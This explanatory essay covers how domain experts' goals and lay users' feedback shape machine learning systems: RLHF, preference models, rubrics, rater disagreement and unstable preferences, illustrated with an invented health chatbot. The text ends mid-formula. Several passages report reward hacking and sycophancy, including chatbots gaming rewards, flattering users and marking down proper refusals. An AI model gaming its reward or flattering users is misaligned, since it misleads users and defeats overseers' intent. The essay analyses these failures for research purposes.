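# Reconciling experts' goals with lay users' feedback in machine learning systems

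## How experts and lay users each shape what a system learns

A machine learning system is a program that learns its behaviour from examples and feedback rather than from rules written by a programmer. Two groups of people shape many such systems. Domain experts, such as doctors or teachers, decide what the system is for and write its goals, rules or scoring guides. Lay users, who have no training in the domain, use the system and rate its outputs, and those ratings are used in further training. The two groups often want much the same thing. When they don't, the finished system reflects a mixture of what each group wants. Each group's influence can depend on details that nobody chose for that purpose, such as how many ratings came from each group or which buttons the interface offered. Reconciling experts' goals with lay feedback means finding out why the groups differ, then deliberately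 setting how much influence each has.

### Expert, developer, lay user

An expert is someone trained in the domain who helps decide what the system should do. A developer is the engineer or team that turns goals and feedback into a trained system. A lay user lacks domain training and either uses the system or rates its output.

Research papers use "expert" and "non-expert" loosely. In *What Makes An Expert?*, Díaz and Smith (2024) reviewed 112 machine learning publications that refer to experts or non-experts, and 51 gave no explicit criteria for who counted as either. In one, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) use "expert annotators" to mean raters who follow predefined guidelines, a different kind of expertise from a clinician's or a teacher's.

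Experts need to be distinguished from developers because a goal can be distorted as it passes from one to the other. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, split the task of giving a system its goal into working out what the goal is, conveying it to the system, and getting the system to turn it into the right actions. For simplicity they write of a single "operator", but they note that different parties may create, operate and control a system. With a medical or educational system, clinicians or teachers are likely to work out the goal and engineers to convey it. If the system then behaves badly, the experts may have written a poor goal, or the developers may have reduced a good one to a crude score. Rewriting the experts' guidelines fixes only the first problem. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) makes the same distinction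 in its example of an automated life-insurance application, where the development team knows the mathematics and a medical team and an insurance specialist know what the data mean.

Experts rarely help set a system's goals. In the publications that Díaz and Smith reviewed, experts most often supplied data (37 instances) or explained established facts to the developers (32). In only 4 instances did they help decide what an algorithm should predict and how people should use it. These counts are a snapshot, since the search covered only paper titles, but interviews suggest a similar pattern. For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building systems for low-resource settings and found that the developers treated domain experts, including farmers and radiologists, as data collectors.

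Lay users can also have relevant knowledge. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) distinguishes formal knowledge (theories from textbooks), instrumental knowledge (how to apply them) and personal knowledge (lived experience). Each can concern machine learning, the domain of the data or the wider social setting. Someone who has lived with diabetes for twenty years may have no formal medical knowledge but a great deal of personal knowledge. If they dislike an answer that a clinician approves, they may have noticed a problem the clinician missed.

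### An invented case

Suppose a company builds a health-advice chatbot. A group of clinicians writes its goal, which is to give accurate information, say plainly which symptoms need a doctor and how soon, avoid diagnosing, and admit uncertainty. Developers train the chatbot. Members of the public then use it and press thumbs up or thumbs down under each answer.

A user writes that she has had a headache for three days. Answer A says it is probably tension and suggests rest and water. Answer B asks whether the pain came on suddenly and whether she has a fever or a stiff neck, and explains that any of these would be a reason to seek care today. Clinicians prefer B, but many users press thumbs up for A, which is short and calming. These preferences alone don't show that either group is wrong.

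### The routes by which wishes enter

The most direct way for experts to shape what a system learns is to add a reward term, one component of the objective, which is the quantity that training increases. The clinicians might ask for a deduction whenever the chatbot names a diagnosis. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that hand-written rewards are risky because success is hard to define and training can produce behaviour that scores well without serving the purpose, a failure known as reward hacking. For example, a chatbot rewarded for mentioning doctors could end every reply with "see your doctor", even when the user doesn't need one. Experts can also write a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points for each, or label individual answers as acceptable or not. They can also write guidelines for other people who rate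 answers, and even one instruction can affect how the model behaves. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) told their raters to reward epistemic humility. The resulting model sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and the researchers suspected that the instruction was part of the cause.

Lay users shape what a system learns mostly by reacting to its outputs. Some reactions are explicit, such as a score out of five, a choice between two answers, or a thumbs up or down. Others are implicit, such as clicking a link, carrying on the conversation or coming back the next day. Kaufmann and colleagues note that implicit signals are often far easier to collect but harder to learn from, because the person was acting for some other purpose. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to give consistent scores,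 though each choice provides little information.

The Meta work shows how much developers must interpret even a simple button press. Han and colleagues used the "Love" reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message, as their signal of user satisfaction. They chose it because a ten-point rise in the share of hearts on a person's first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the person was still active in the second week. Only about one message in a thousand received a heart, so the team assembled a million examples, raised the share of hearts among them to a tenth, and trained a model to predict which answers would earn one. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although many users presumably liked an answer without reacting to it.

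Training a chatbot on this prediction, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety, increased the number of hearts it received. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell and its tone turned bubbly. Giving the signal too much weight also produced replies that ended with "Bye! Sending Love!". The prediction model marked down some proper refusals, because users seldom react warmly to a refusal. This is a greater problem for anyone with a professional standard to uphold. The same pressure would apply to the clinicians' chatbot each time it told someone to go to hospital. OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users.

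### From choices to a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the standard way to turn such reactions into behaviour. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described the version that many later systems followed. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3, an existing language model, to imitate those answers. Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the developers used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly a person would rate an output. Finally, the language model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaced the human raters in this last step, including in cases unlike any they had seen.

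After training with this method, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) produced outputs that the contractors preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that the trained model followed a mixture of several groups' preferences. The contractors chose between outputs, while the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the data, determined what the training covered. Those customers came off a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI's employees. None of these roles implied domain expertise.

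Most reward models rest on a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every answer a score r and links the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Suppose the chatbot's reward model scores the calming answer A at 2 and the questioning answer B at 1. The difference is 1, and 1/(1 + exp(-1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 2 would give about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted percentages fit people's actual choices as closely as possible.

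The percentage depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the zero of the scale is arbitrary for each prompt. If both answers to the headache question were dangerous, a comparison would still produce a winner, and no one could tell from the data that a clinician would have rejected both. Experts therefore need another way to give the system a standard of the form "never do this".

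### One reward for everyone who answers

The Bradley-Terry model has a single r and no term for who is choosing, so it attributes disagreement to random variation around one shared scale of quality. It fits a figure of 73 per cent equally well whether every user picks A about three times in four, or 73 per cent of users always pick A and the rest always pick B. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that choices between pairs cannot reveal the underlying types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers. Developers can at least keep the distinction they already know about by recording whether each choice came from an expert or a lay user.

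If they pool the answers instead, the outcome depends on how many people they recruit from each group. Suppose the developers of the invented chatbot collect 1,000 choices between A and B, 900 from users and 100 from clinicians, and that 70 per cent of users and 10 per cent of clinicians choose A. A gets 640 votes, and the reward model will score it about 0.58 higher than B. With 500 choices from each group and the same opinions, A would get 400 votes and B would score about 0.41 higher.

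Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of this effect. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences people's choices but does not reach the reward model. A leading example is the rater's identity. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it would beat the others on average. This ranking reflects how often people prefer an answer, but not how much it matters to them. Their example is a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority, but poorer students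 lose information that their place at college may depend on.

Every method of training on many people's feedback must combine it somehow, and a vote count is at least familiar, but the developers did not choose this voting rule and may not know that they are using one. Changing the algorithm does not remove the problem. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) observes that it inherits the same problem because it also does not specify whose preferences count. Some methods separate groups of raters, but according to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods still assume one underlying reward and in effect treat disagreement as noise.

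### Agreement beyond chance

Deciding whether disagreement is noise depends partly on measurement, usually with an agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. A value of 1 means full agreement and 0 means chance level. Common coefficients include kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC), which suit different types of rating.

The correction for chance can be large. If two users of the chatbot each press thumbs up on 90 per cent of answers without reading them, they will agree 82 per cent of the time, but a coefficient such as kappa will be zero. Ouyang and colleagues report that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, before any correction for chance. If the two answers in each comparison were equally likely to win, chance alone would give 50 per cent agreement. The coefficient would then be 0.46, because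 73 per cent is 23 of the 50 points between chance and full agreement. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so for most of the data nobody could tell whether a judgement was unusual.

Experts and lay users diverge as groups only when the difference between them is larger than the disagreement within each group would explain. If the clinicians hardly agree among themselves about the headache answers, there is no expert view for the users to disagree with.

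### Why a gap might appear, and what to do in which order

A real gap between experts and lay users can have at least three causes, each of which needs its own test. The measurement may be faulty. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may reflect an answer's length or tone rather than its worth, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful. The groups may also have different information. For example, clinicians know which headaches are dangerous, while users know that the nearest surgery has no appointments for a fortnight. Or the groups may hold different values, and would still weigh reassurance against caution differently if they had the same information.

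The experts write their goal down before anyone collects feedback, so that users' reactions can be compared with it. The developers then gather lay feedback and check that people give the same answer when asked again. Next, they measure where the two groups disagree and investigate why. Better measurement and shared information may resolve some of the disagreements. Experts and users try to settle the rest among themselves, and only the remaining differences go into the training objective as an explicit weighting or constraint. Members of both groups check the trained system before release and again once the public is using it. If users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings reflect tone, weighting them will train the system further toward the tone users prefer. Teams will still be tempted to go straight to the weighting, because engineers can do that step alone.

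## Getting the experts' goal written down

The clinicians in the invented case wrote their goal as a single sentence, which included an instruction to avoid diagnosing. A developer who receives only that sentence still has to decide whether "this sounds like tension" counts as a diagnosis, and how much a cold tone matters compared with a missed warning sign. The clinicians can make these clinical decisions themselves by writing the goal in a form that training can use, though every such form loses part of what they meant.

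### Rules, rubrics, examples and reward functions

A rule, such as "never tell a user to stop a prescribed medicine", sets an absolute limit, which choices between pairs of answers cannot convey. But a rule allows no degrees, and people can agree on its wording while meaning different things by it. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes nine software developers who were writing automatic checks for a program that picked out well-known names from tweets. All wanted a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the program to ignore "#Nike" altogether, and another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Their software turned both wishes into the same check for the "#" character, which suited only the developer who wanted Nike listed.

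A rubric lets experts score how well an answer meets each criterion. Clinicians could give an answer up to five points for naming warning signs and up to five for tone. Adding the points assumes that strength on one criterion makes up for weakness on another, so a kind answer that overlooks signs of meningitis could score the same as a brusque one that catches them. The experts have to specify which weaknesses can't be offset this way.

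Labels on actual answers capture judgements that experts can't explain, but they don't record the reasons for them. If the clinicians reject the invented answer A, which says that a three-day headache is probably tension, a model could learn to avoid the word "tension", to avoid short answers or to ask about fever. More examples make the model less likely to learn the wrong lesson but take more of the clinicians' time.

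A reward function is a formula that scores a system's behaviour, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. It makes trade-offs exact: a missed emergency might lose 50 points and an unnecessary referral 1. Its author has to foresee which behaviour will score highest, and anything left out of the formula has no effect on the score. Most teams will need to combine rules for absolute limits, a rubric for matters of degree and labelled examples for what nobody could put into words.

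Developers then have to turn the experts' statements into a change in training. Chen, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on Incorporating Expert Feedback into Model Updates*, classify the ways of doing so. They separate general statements about how a model should behave (domain-level feedback) from information about particular cases (observation-level feedback). Both kinds can change any of three parts of training, which looks for

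the θ in Θ that minimises the sum of L(x, y; θ) over all examples (x, y) in D

Here D is the data, L is the loss function (a measure of the error on one example), θ stands for the model's parameters, and Θ is the set of parameter values the developers allow. The table applies the scheme to two invented comments on the chatbot.

| Expert's comment | Change to the data | Change to the loss function | Change to the parameters |
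|---|---|---|---|
| General: "Advice should not depend on how politely the user writes" | Add a rude version of each question with the same correct answer | Penalise any difference between the scores for polite and rude versions | In a simple model, set the weight on politeness to zero |
| Particular: "This headache answer is wrong, because the user is 70" | Add the clinician's label for that answer | Make an error on that case count for more | Add the user's age as an input |

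Developers can act on an expert's remark by changing the data or the loss, and this choice is easy to overlook. Chen and colleagues imagine a lawyer who reviews a model that predicts reoffending and remarks that one factor usually has little importance. Developers could generate data in which the factor has no connection with the outcome. Or they could change the loss from L to L + λR, where R measures how far the model relies on the factor and λ sets the weight of R relative to fitting the data. The lawyer didn't specify λ, so a developer will choose it, and experts can ask about its value if they want to know how their advice was used.

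Sometimes an expert has only a vague sense of what a model should not do. Chen and colleagues suggest asking the expert a series of questions about pairs of cases, so that developers can infer the constraint from the answers. They also note that an expert may conclude that no model suits the task, and a form with only boxes for scores has no place to record that opinion.

The scheme covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it fits the training of a reward model but not the later step of RLHF. Many of the methods Chen and colleagues review did not involve domain experts. The scheme is more useful for deciding how to use feedback than for obtaining it, which has its own difficulties.

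### When experts disagree

A group of experts may not share one goal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to judge replies from language models to imaginary users in distress. The research team wrote the users' messages, covering conditions from ADHD to psychosis at three levels of severity and three of directness, and collected 360 replies from four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going through a rubric and discussing practice ratings. Each then worked alone, scoring every reply from 1 to 5 on eight criteria such as correctness, empathy and severity of potential harm.

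They agreed poorly on all eight. The intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers (how clearly a reply states the limits of an AI system) to 0.295 for active listening, and values below 0.40 are poor by a common guideline. Averaging three people's scores is more reliable than using one person's, but even for the averages the highest coefficient was 0.556.

The six replies that divided the psychiatrists most all concerned suicide or self-harm. Averaged over each category, the psychiatrists' scores differed from their mean by 0.598 points for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for ADHD. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed subjects, although disagreement in their data was marginally higher for hallucinations, at 0.602. The differences between categories are modest, since the psychiatrists were roughly half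 a point from their mean on every subject.

Interviews after the scoring suggested why the psychiatrists disagreed. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the person would stay in the conversation and seek help. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted the system's limits made explicit. The disagreement was clearest on boundaries, where C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, including 163 of the 170 to which A gave a 4. C explained that a reply earned a high mark only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, so averaging A's 4 and C's 2 to get a 3 would reflect neither standard.

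Jafari and colleagues conclude that better calibration (more practice in applying the rubric the same way) could not resolve such differences. They argue that the psychiatrists had already had a 90-minute calibration session, that the interviews revealed considered positions rather than confusion, and that longer discussion might only produce conformity. Their study cannot establish this, because no other group had longer or different training for comparison. Each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so an erratic rater is hard to tell from one with firm but unusual views. Only one person held each outlook, so the study cannot separate the outlook from that person's habits. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge among the study's limitations that further calibration might resolve some of the differences.

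The rubric may have caused part of the disagreement. On boundaries, level 2 describes a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while level 4 describes one that states its role clearly and recommends professional care. A reply that has no disclaimer but sends the user to a doctor fits neither level. C seems to have based the score on the missing disclaimer, and A on the referral. Splitting the criterion in two might have removed much of the difference between their scores.

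The harm scores are also puzzling. On the printed scale, 5 means no foreseeable harm, but the analysis treats high scores as signs of greater harm. The study presents C as the psychiatrist most worried about harm, yet by the printed scale C found the replies least harmful. Either the analysis reversed the scale or some of the psychiatrists did. If it was the psychiatrists, calibration would have corrected the mistake.

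C's position on disclaimers still looks too consistent to be careless. Practice with a rubric can't settle whether a chatbot should remind every user that it is an AI, so someone has to decide. Once the group adopts a rule, however, A and C could both check whether a reply follows it, whatever they think of the rule. Psychiatry may also be an unusually hard field. Jafari and colleagues cite trials of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, where agreement on diagnoses ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the disorder.

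Their practical advice holds even if their claim about calibration is too strong. They recommend calculating agreement for each criterion before averaging, asking experts to state their outlook before they start, and treating wide disagreement as a reason for caution or human review. For a service with one known purpose, such as a crisis line, they suggest giving more weight to experts whose outlook suits it.

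### Criteria that experts cannot put into words

A single expert may also be unable to write down the standard they apply. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine people who had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. Three were researchers in language technology and six worked in the IT industry. Lin's team tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, reproduce each person's scores by editing selected parameters. One version of the edit used the person's professional background, and another added the person's own account of how they scored.

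Adding the stated criteria lowered the share of exact matches for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and made no difference for one. Most drops were under five percentage points, but for one expert the share fell from about 32 to 18 per cent. When the team also added the experts' explanations of particular scores, the share was again lower than with background alone for seven of the nine.

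Lin and colleagues suggest that much of the experts' judgement is tacit, meaning that they use it without being able to state it. Another possibility is that the experts, who described their criteria after scoring, gave a tidied account of decisions made on other grounds. The problem may also lie with the model, which was small, or with the editing. The researchers used a single method, and most work on such editing has been about changing facts rather than standards of judgement. Even with background alone, the model matched the experts' scores only 20 to 39 per cent of the time. The experiment is a good reason to test a written standard before relying on it, but weak evidence that the experts described theirs wrongly.

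The experts' standard may also change over time. When experts rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. There may have been as few as eight cases, so the exact rate means little. Lay users' ratings can be unstable too, but a team that tests only the users will expect a level of consistency from them that its experts might not meet.

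The scores for some qualities were much harder to reproduce than others. Across experts and rounds of editing, the model matched 36 per cent of the scores for technical validity and 4 per cent of those for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues think the easier qualities are those a reader can judge from the proposal itself. Market size doesn't fit this explanation well. They list it among the judgements that often need outside knowledge, yet the model matched 34 per cent of the market-size scores.

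Scored examples helped more than stated criteria. One example raised the average match from about 16 to 22 per cent, and six raised it to 25. Adding more than six brought no consistent gain. A single example could add from 2.5 to 8 percentage points, depending on which one was chosen. For the hypothetical chatbot, a few headache cases that clinicians find hard to judge may help more than a long list of easy ones.

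People also change their criteria while they score, which *Who Validates the Validators?* calls criteria drift. Its nine participants spent up to 40 minutes with a program that suggested criteria, collected thumbs up or down on outputs, and looked for automatic checks that matched those grades. Five participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had insisted that every name on the list be a proper noun, but after seeing how the outputs varied, they wanted this only for most names. Another participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also had to grade outputs to work out what their criteria were.

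These were developers working on tweets, and clinicians start with professional standards that may drift less. But *Who Validates the Validators?* cites earlier research on teachers, who often revise a marking scheme as they grade assignments. It also questions whether criteria ever settle, because each change to a system can produce outputs nobody has considered yet.

Drift improves the goal when experts add a criterion after a failure they didn't foresee, but damages it when they relax a criterion because the system keeps failing it. The standard then falls to whatever the system can already do. If the hypothetical clinicians stop requiring a question about sudden onset because the chatbot seldom asks one, the developers will no longer see from the rubric that this needs fixing.

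Experts can allow for drift by looking at real outputs before they write anything. One participant who had skipped this step thought everyone should have to see at least 20 examples first. After each change of wording, the experts should note the reason and rescore the earlier cases. Another participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with previous grades, which defeats the purpose of asking for a judgement. The team can also have a clinician who didn't help write the rubric score cases with the finished version. If that person's scores differ widely from the writers', the rubric probably leaves out something the writers were using.

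### Goals with unintended results

Experts who agree and write clearly can still be wrong about what their goal will make a system do. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) formalise this mistake in *Expectation Alignment*. They start from what a person expects to happen and treat the reward function as that person's attempt to bring it about. An expectation consists of a set of states and a limit on how often the system should be in them, such as "never" or "more than never". A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every behaviour the person thinks it could produce would meet all their expectations in the world as they believe it to be. It is *misspecified* if at least one of the highest-scoring behaviours in the real world breaks an expectation.

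Mechergui and Sreedharan give the example of a machine with two buttons. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and after pressing either the machine can do nothing more. A supervisor wants the safe state but is mistaken about which button leads to it. Any reward function that he would approve favours the button he believes to be safe, so the machine ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that produced the right result would look wrong to him. Redrafting the reward function more carefully would not help, because his mistake is about what the buttons do. Mechergui and Sreedharan use the example to prove that in some situations no reward function is both acceptable to the person and correct in practice.

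The proof depends on the machine being unable to act once it reaches an end state, which leaves only button presses to reward. If the supervisor could reward arrival in the safe state, his confusion about the buttons would do no harm. Experts should therefore write down the result they want as well as the means. The hypothetical clinicians might award points for telling a user to see her own doctor this week, believing that appointments are available. If her doctor has no appointments for two weeks, the chatbot still earns the points even though nobody examines her. The goal "a clinician sees her within the week" is harder to measure, but writing it down would alert the developers to the problem.

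Mechergui and Sreedharan's remedy is a program that takes the stated reward function and a description of the person's beliefs, and works out which states every highest-scoring behaviour would visit and which states none would. The person may want to reach the first group and avoid the second. The program looks for a behaviour that does all of this in the real setting. If it finds none, it asks the person whether a particular state really matters. On grid puzzles of up to 144 squares, it needed between one and fourteen questions on average. The tests used a simulated person rather than real people. The researchers gave the program that person's beliefs and correct answers to its questions, which are the two things hardest to get from a real expert.

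In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, all but one of them students. They were future developers rather than domain experts. Each had an hour to train a simulated creature to avoid hunger for as many of 200 time steps as possible. The creature lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants chose a learning algorithm and its settings, then assigned points to four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. A correct assignment would have given one point for every step without hunger and zero otherwise.

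Only 47 per cent of them submitted points that encoded the task for every placement of the food and water. Most went wrong by ranking the four conditions by how good each seemed and giving out points to match, but training adds points up over time. One participant gave 0.3 points for being hungry but not thirsty, which seems fair for partial progress. The best policy under that scheme was to stay at the water and keep drinking, collecting 0.3 points at every step.

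A rubric can go wrong in this way too. Giving one point for each clarifying question makes sense when clinicians assess a single reply. But if training adds up the points over a whole conversation, the invented chatbot could score highest by asking question after question and delaying the advice to go to hospital.

Participants tried about four sets of points each, but repeated tinkering did not reliably help. Of the 22 who tried several sets and settled on one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a set that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a model that learns the quirks of its training data. In a separate computer experiment, they ranked 5,196 sets of points by how well the creature learned from them, and the ranking under one setting of the learning algorithm hardly predicted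 the ranking under another. Developers therefore need to recheck a set of points that worked in one round of training after they change the method. This was a toy task done in a short time, but if people who have studied reinforcement learning misjudge four numbers, clinicians who have to choose forty are unlikely to do better.

Clinicians can judge replies, though, so the developers can use their judgment to test the written goal before training starts. The developers generate many replies to the same question, or many whole conversations, score them by the written goal, and show the clinicians the highest-scoring ones. If no clinician would want to send the top reply, the developers need to revise the goal.

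### A procedure for writing the goal

The steps below combine these remedies. None of the studies tested the whole sequence, so it is only a sensible starting point, and a team should keep the scores needed to tell whether it works.

1. Each expert looks at about 20 outputs and then drafts the goal alone. The draft covers what should happen to the user, what must never happen, and the expert's general outlook. Working alone protects against the conformity that worried Jafari and colleagues. The outputs should come from the system that the team means to train, because the psychiatrists' disagreements varied with the model that had written the reply.

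2. One person combines the drafts without smoothing over their conflicts, and all the experts separately score the same set of cases. They write a brief reason beside each score at the time, not weeks later.

3. The experts discuss the cases on which their scores were furthest apart. For each one they ask whether they read the wording differently, assumed different facts about the user, or wanted different things from the system. Clearer wording or an agreed fact will settle some of these cases.

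4. They revise the text. Any criterion that joins two questions becomes two criteria, and anything that no total score should excuse becomes a rule. The experts give a reason for every change and mark those that lower the standard. The developers then bring back the highest-scoring candidate replies for inspection.

5. The experts score again, alone, on new cases. New cases show whether they agree on more than the examples they have discussed. Some of the cases appear twice, a week or more apart, to supply the repeat ratings that Jafari and colleagues lacked. If each invented clinician gives the same disclaimer score on 18 of 20 repeated replies, but any two clinicians match on only 8, they hold different standards. If each repeats only 10 of their own scores, the wording is too vague or they have no settled view.

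6. The team records what stays in dispute, with the reasons on each side, the reply that each side would want, and the name of whoever chose between them. It keeps every expert's scores separately and does not store only the average. In the invented case the entry on disclaimers might say that four clinicians want a reminder in every reply and two want one only when a user asks for a diagnosis, and that the medical director has chosen the reminder in every reply until the group has discussed it with users.

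## Collecting lay feedback and testing whether it is stable

The clinicians in the hypothetical case scored some replies twice to see whether their own standards were consistent. Users' ratings need the same test before anyone compares them with the clinicians' goal. If a user gives the calming headache answer a thumbs up on Monday and a thumbs down on Thursday, the developers can learn little from either rating. They would miss this change in most feedback datasets, because each person rates each answer only once.

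### Answers without a settled preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, connect the problem to sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964, Philip Converse reported that on several issues, people's answers to the same political questions were only weakly correlated over time. Many of his respondents seemed to have no stable opinion. Researchers call the answers people give in such cases non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and adding a "don't know" option to a survey can dramatically change the pattern of answers.

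People may also form a preference while they answer, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind. Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference in 1995. A constructed preference carries some information, since the considerations do matter to the person, but a different wording or setting may bring others to mind. In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. Users of the invented chatbot might likewise pick answer A when they see A and B together, yet give B more stars when they rate each alone, so the developers' choice of format would determine which answer users appear to prefer.

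A third difficulty is that people interpret the same word differently. One rater might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another offering practical steps. Each may have a firm preference and report it faithfully while answering a different question from the others.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check whether ratings contain preferences before deciding how to combine them. They would discard or downweight non-attitudes and collect constructed preferences more carefully. If raters misunderstood the task, the developers would fix the form or screen the raters. Only the remaining answers would count as genuine preferences and be used for training.

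### Conflicting ratings in two public datasets

To see how common the problem is, Ghafouri and colleagues used two datasets in which the same person had rated very similar items. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), for which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked with 21 language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on their earlier scores.

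For the second, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a request for help with trafficking children). Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each of 5,692 requests, from harmless to plainly harmful, and then selected mostly borderline ones because they wanted cases that would divide people. The dataset is therefore harder than everyday feedback.

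Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of items that the same person had rated and that a language model judged similar in meaning. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7 per cent) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include differences that a careful rater might have intended. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people, and the researchers judged that four of the seven deserved different scores. In one of those four, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks for pupils' personal details. On the three pairs they considered equivalent, 29 per cent of people gave scores more than 15 points apart, and 17 per cent more than 30 apart. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical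 replies, so in the other 71 pairs, people may have been responding to a real difference.

In a robustness check, the same researchers found a PRISM rate of 55 per cent, using the same similarity threshold but a pool of nearly 44,000 pairs. PRISM participants saw up to four models' replies to each opening message, so a pool that large probably includes rival answers to the same question, which raters should not be expected to score equally. Ghafouri and colleagues also state that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of similar pairs. That is hard to reconcile with the 19.9 per cent figure and may reflect the larger pool.

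The widest gap in PluriHarms came from two requests for help running a nuclear reactor past its safety limits. One person scored the first request 100 and the second, which used different technical terms, 0. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a constructed preference that depended on wording. The rater may instead not have recognised the requests as equivalent, since lay raters can miss what an expert would see. The group as a whole rated the first request 15 points higher, so the wording affected more than a few careless people.

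For a stricter test, Ghafouri and colleagues kept only the PRISM cases in which the message, the reply and the model were identical. In the 44 remaining cases, scores were 35 points apart on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as misunderstandings of the task and 1 as a genuine but unsettled opinion. One constructed preference concerned a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which the same person scored 87 and 54. A reader could reasonably see that reply as balanced or as evasive.

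The 44 cases show that such contradictions happen, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they selected only cases where someone's scores for identical replies differed by at least 15 points, which left out identical replies that someone scored alike. They also classified the cases partly by whether they could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. They could not imagine one about greetings and thanks, so it is unsurprising that they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

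It is also unclear whether these people's opinions changed over time. The PRISM task took 70 minutes on average, and after the first exchange in each conversation participants saw two replies from the same model side by side. A model responding to "thank you" may well produce the same sentence twice. Some of the 44 cases could therefore be identical replies on one screen, which a participant scored differently because the layout made it seem that one had to be better.

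### Removing the inconsistent raters

Inconsistency matters most if it changes what a system learns. Ghafouri and colleagues tested its effect on harm labels in PluriHarms, using a different measure. They grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each person and theme:

inconsistency = variance of the person's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of that person's scores

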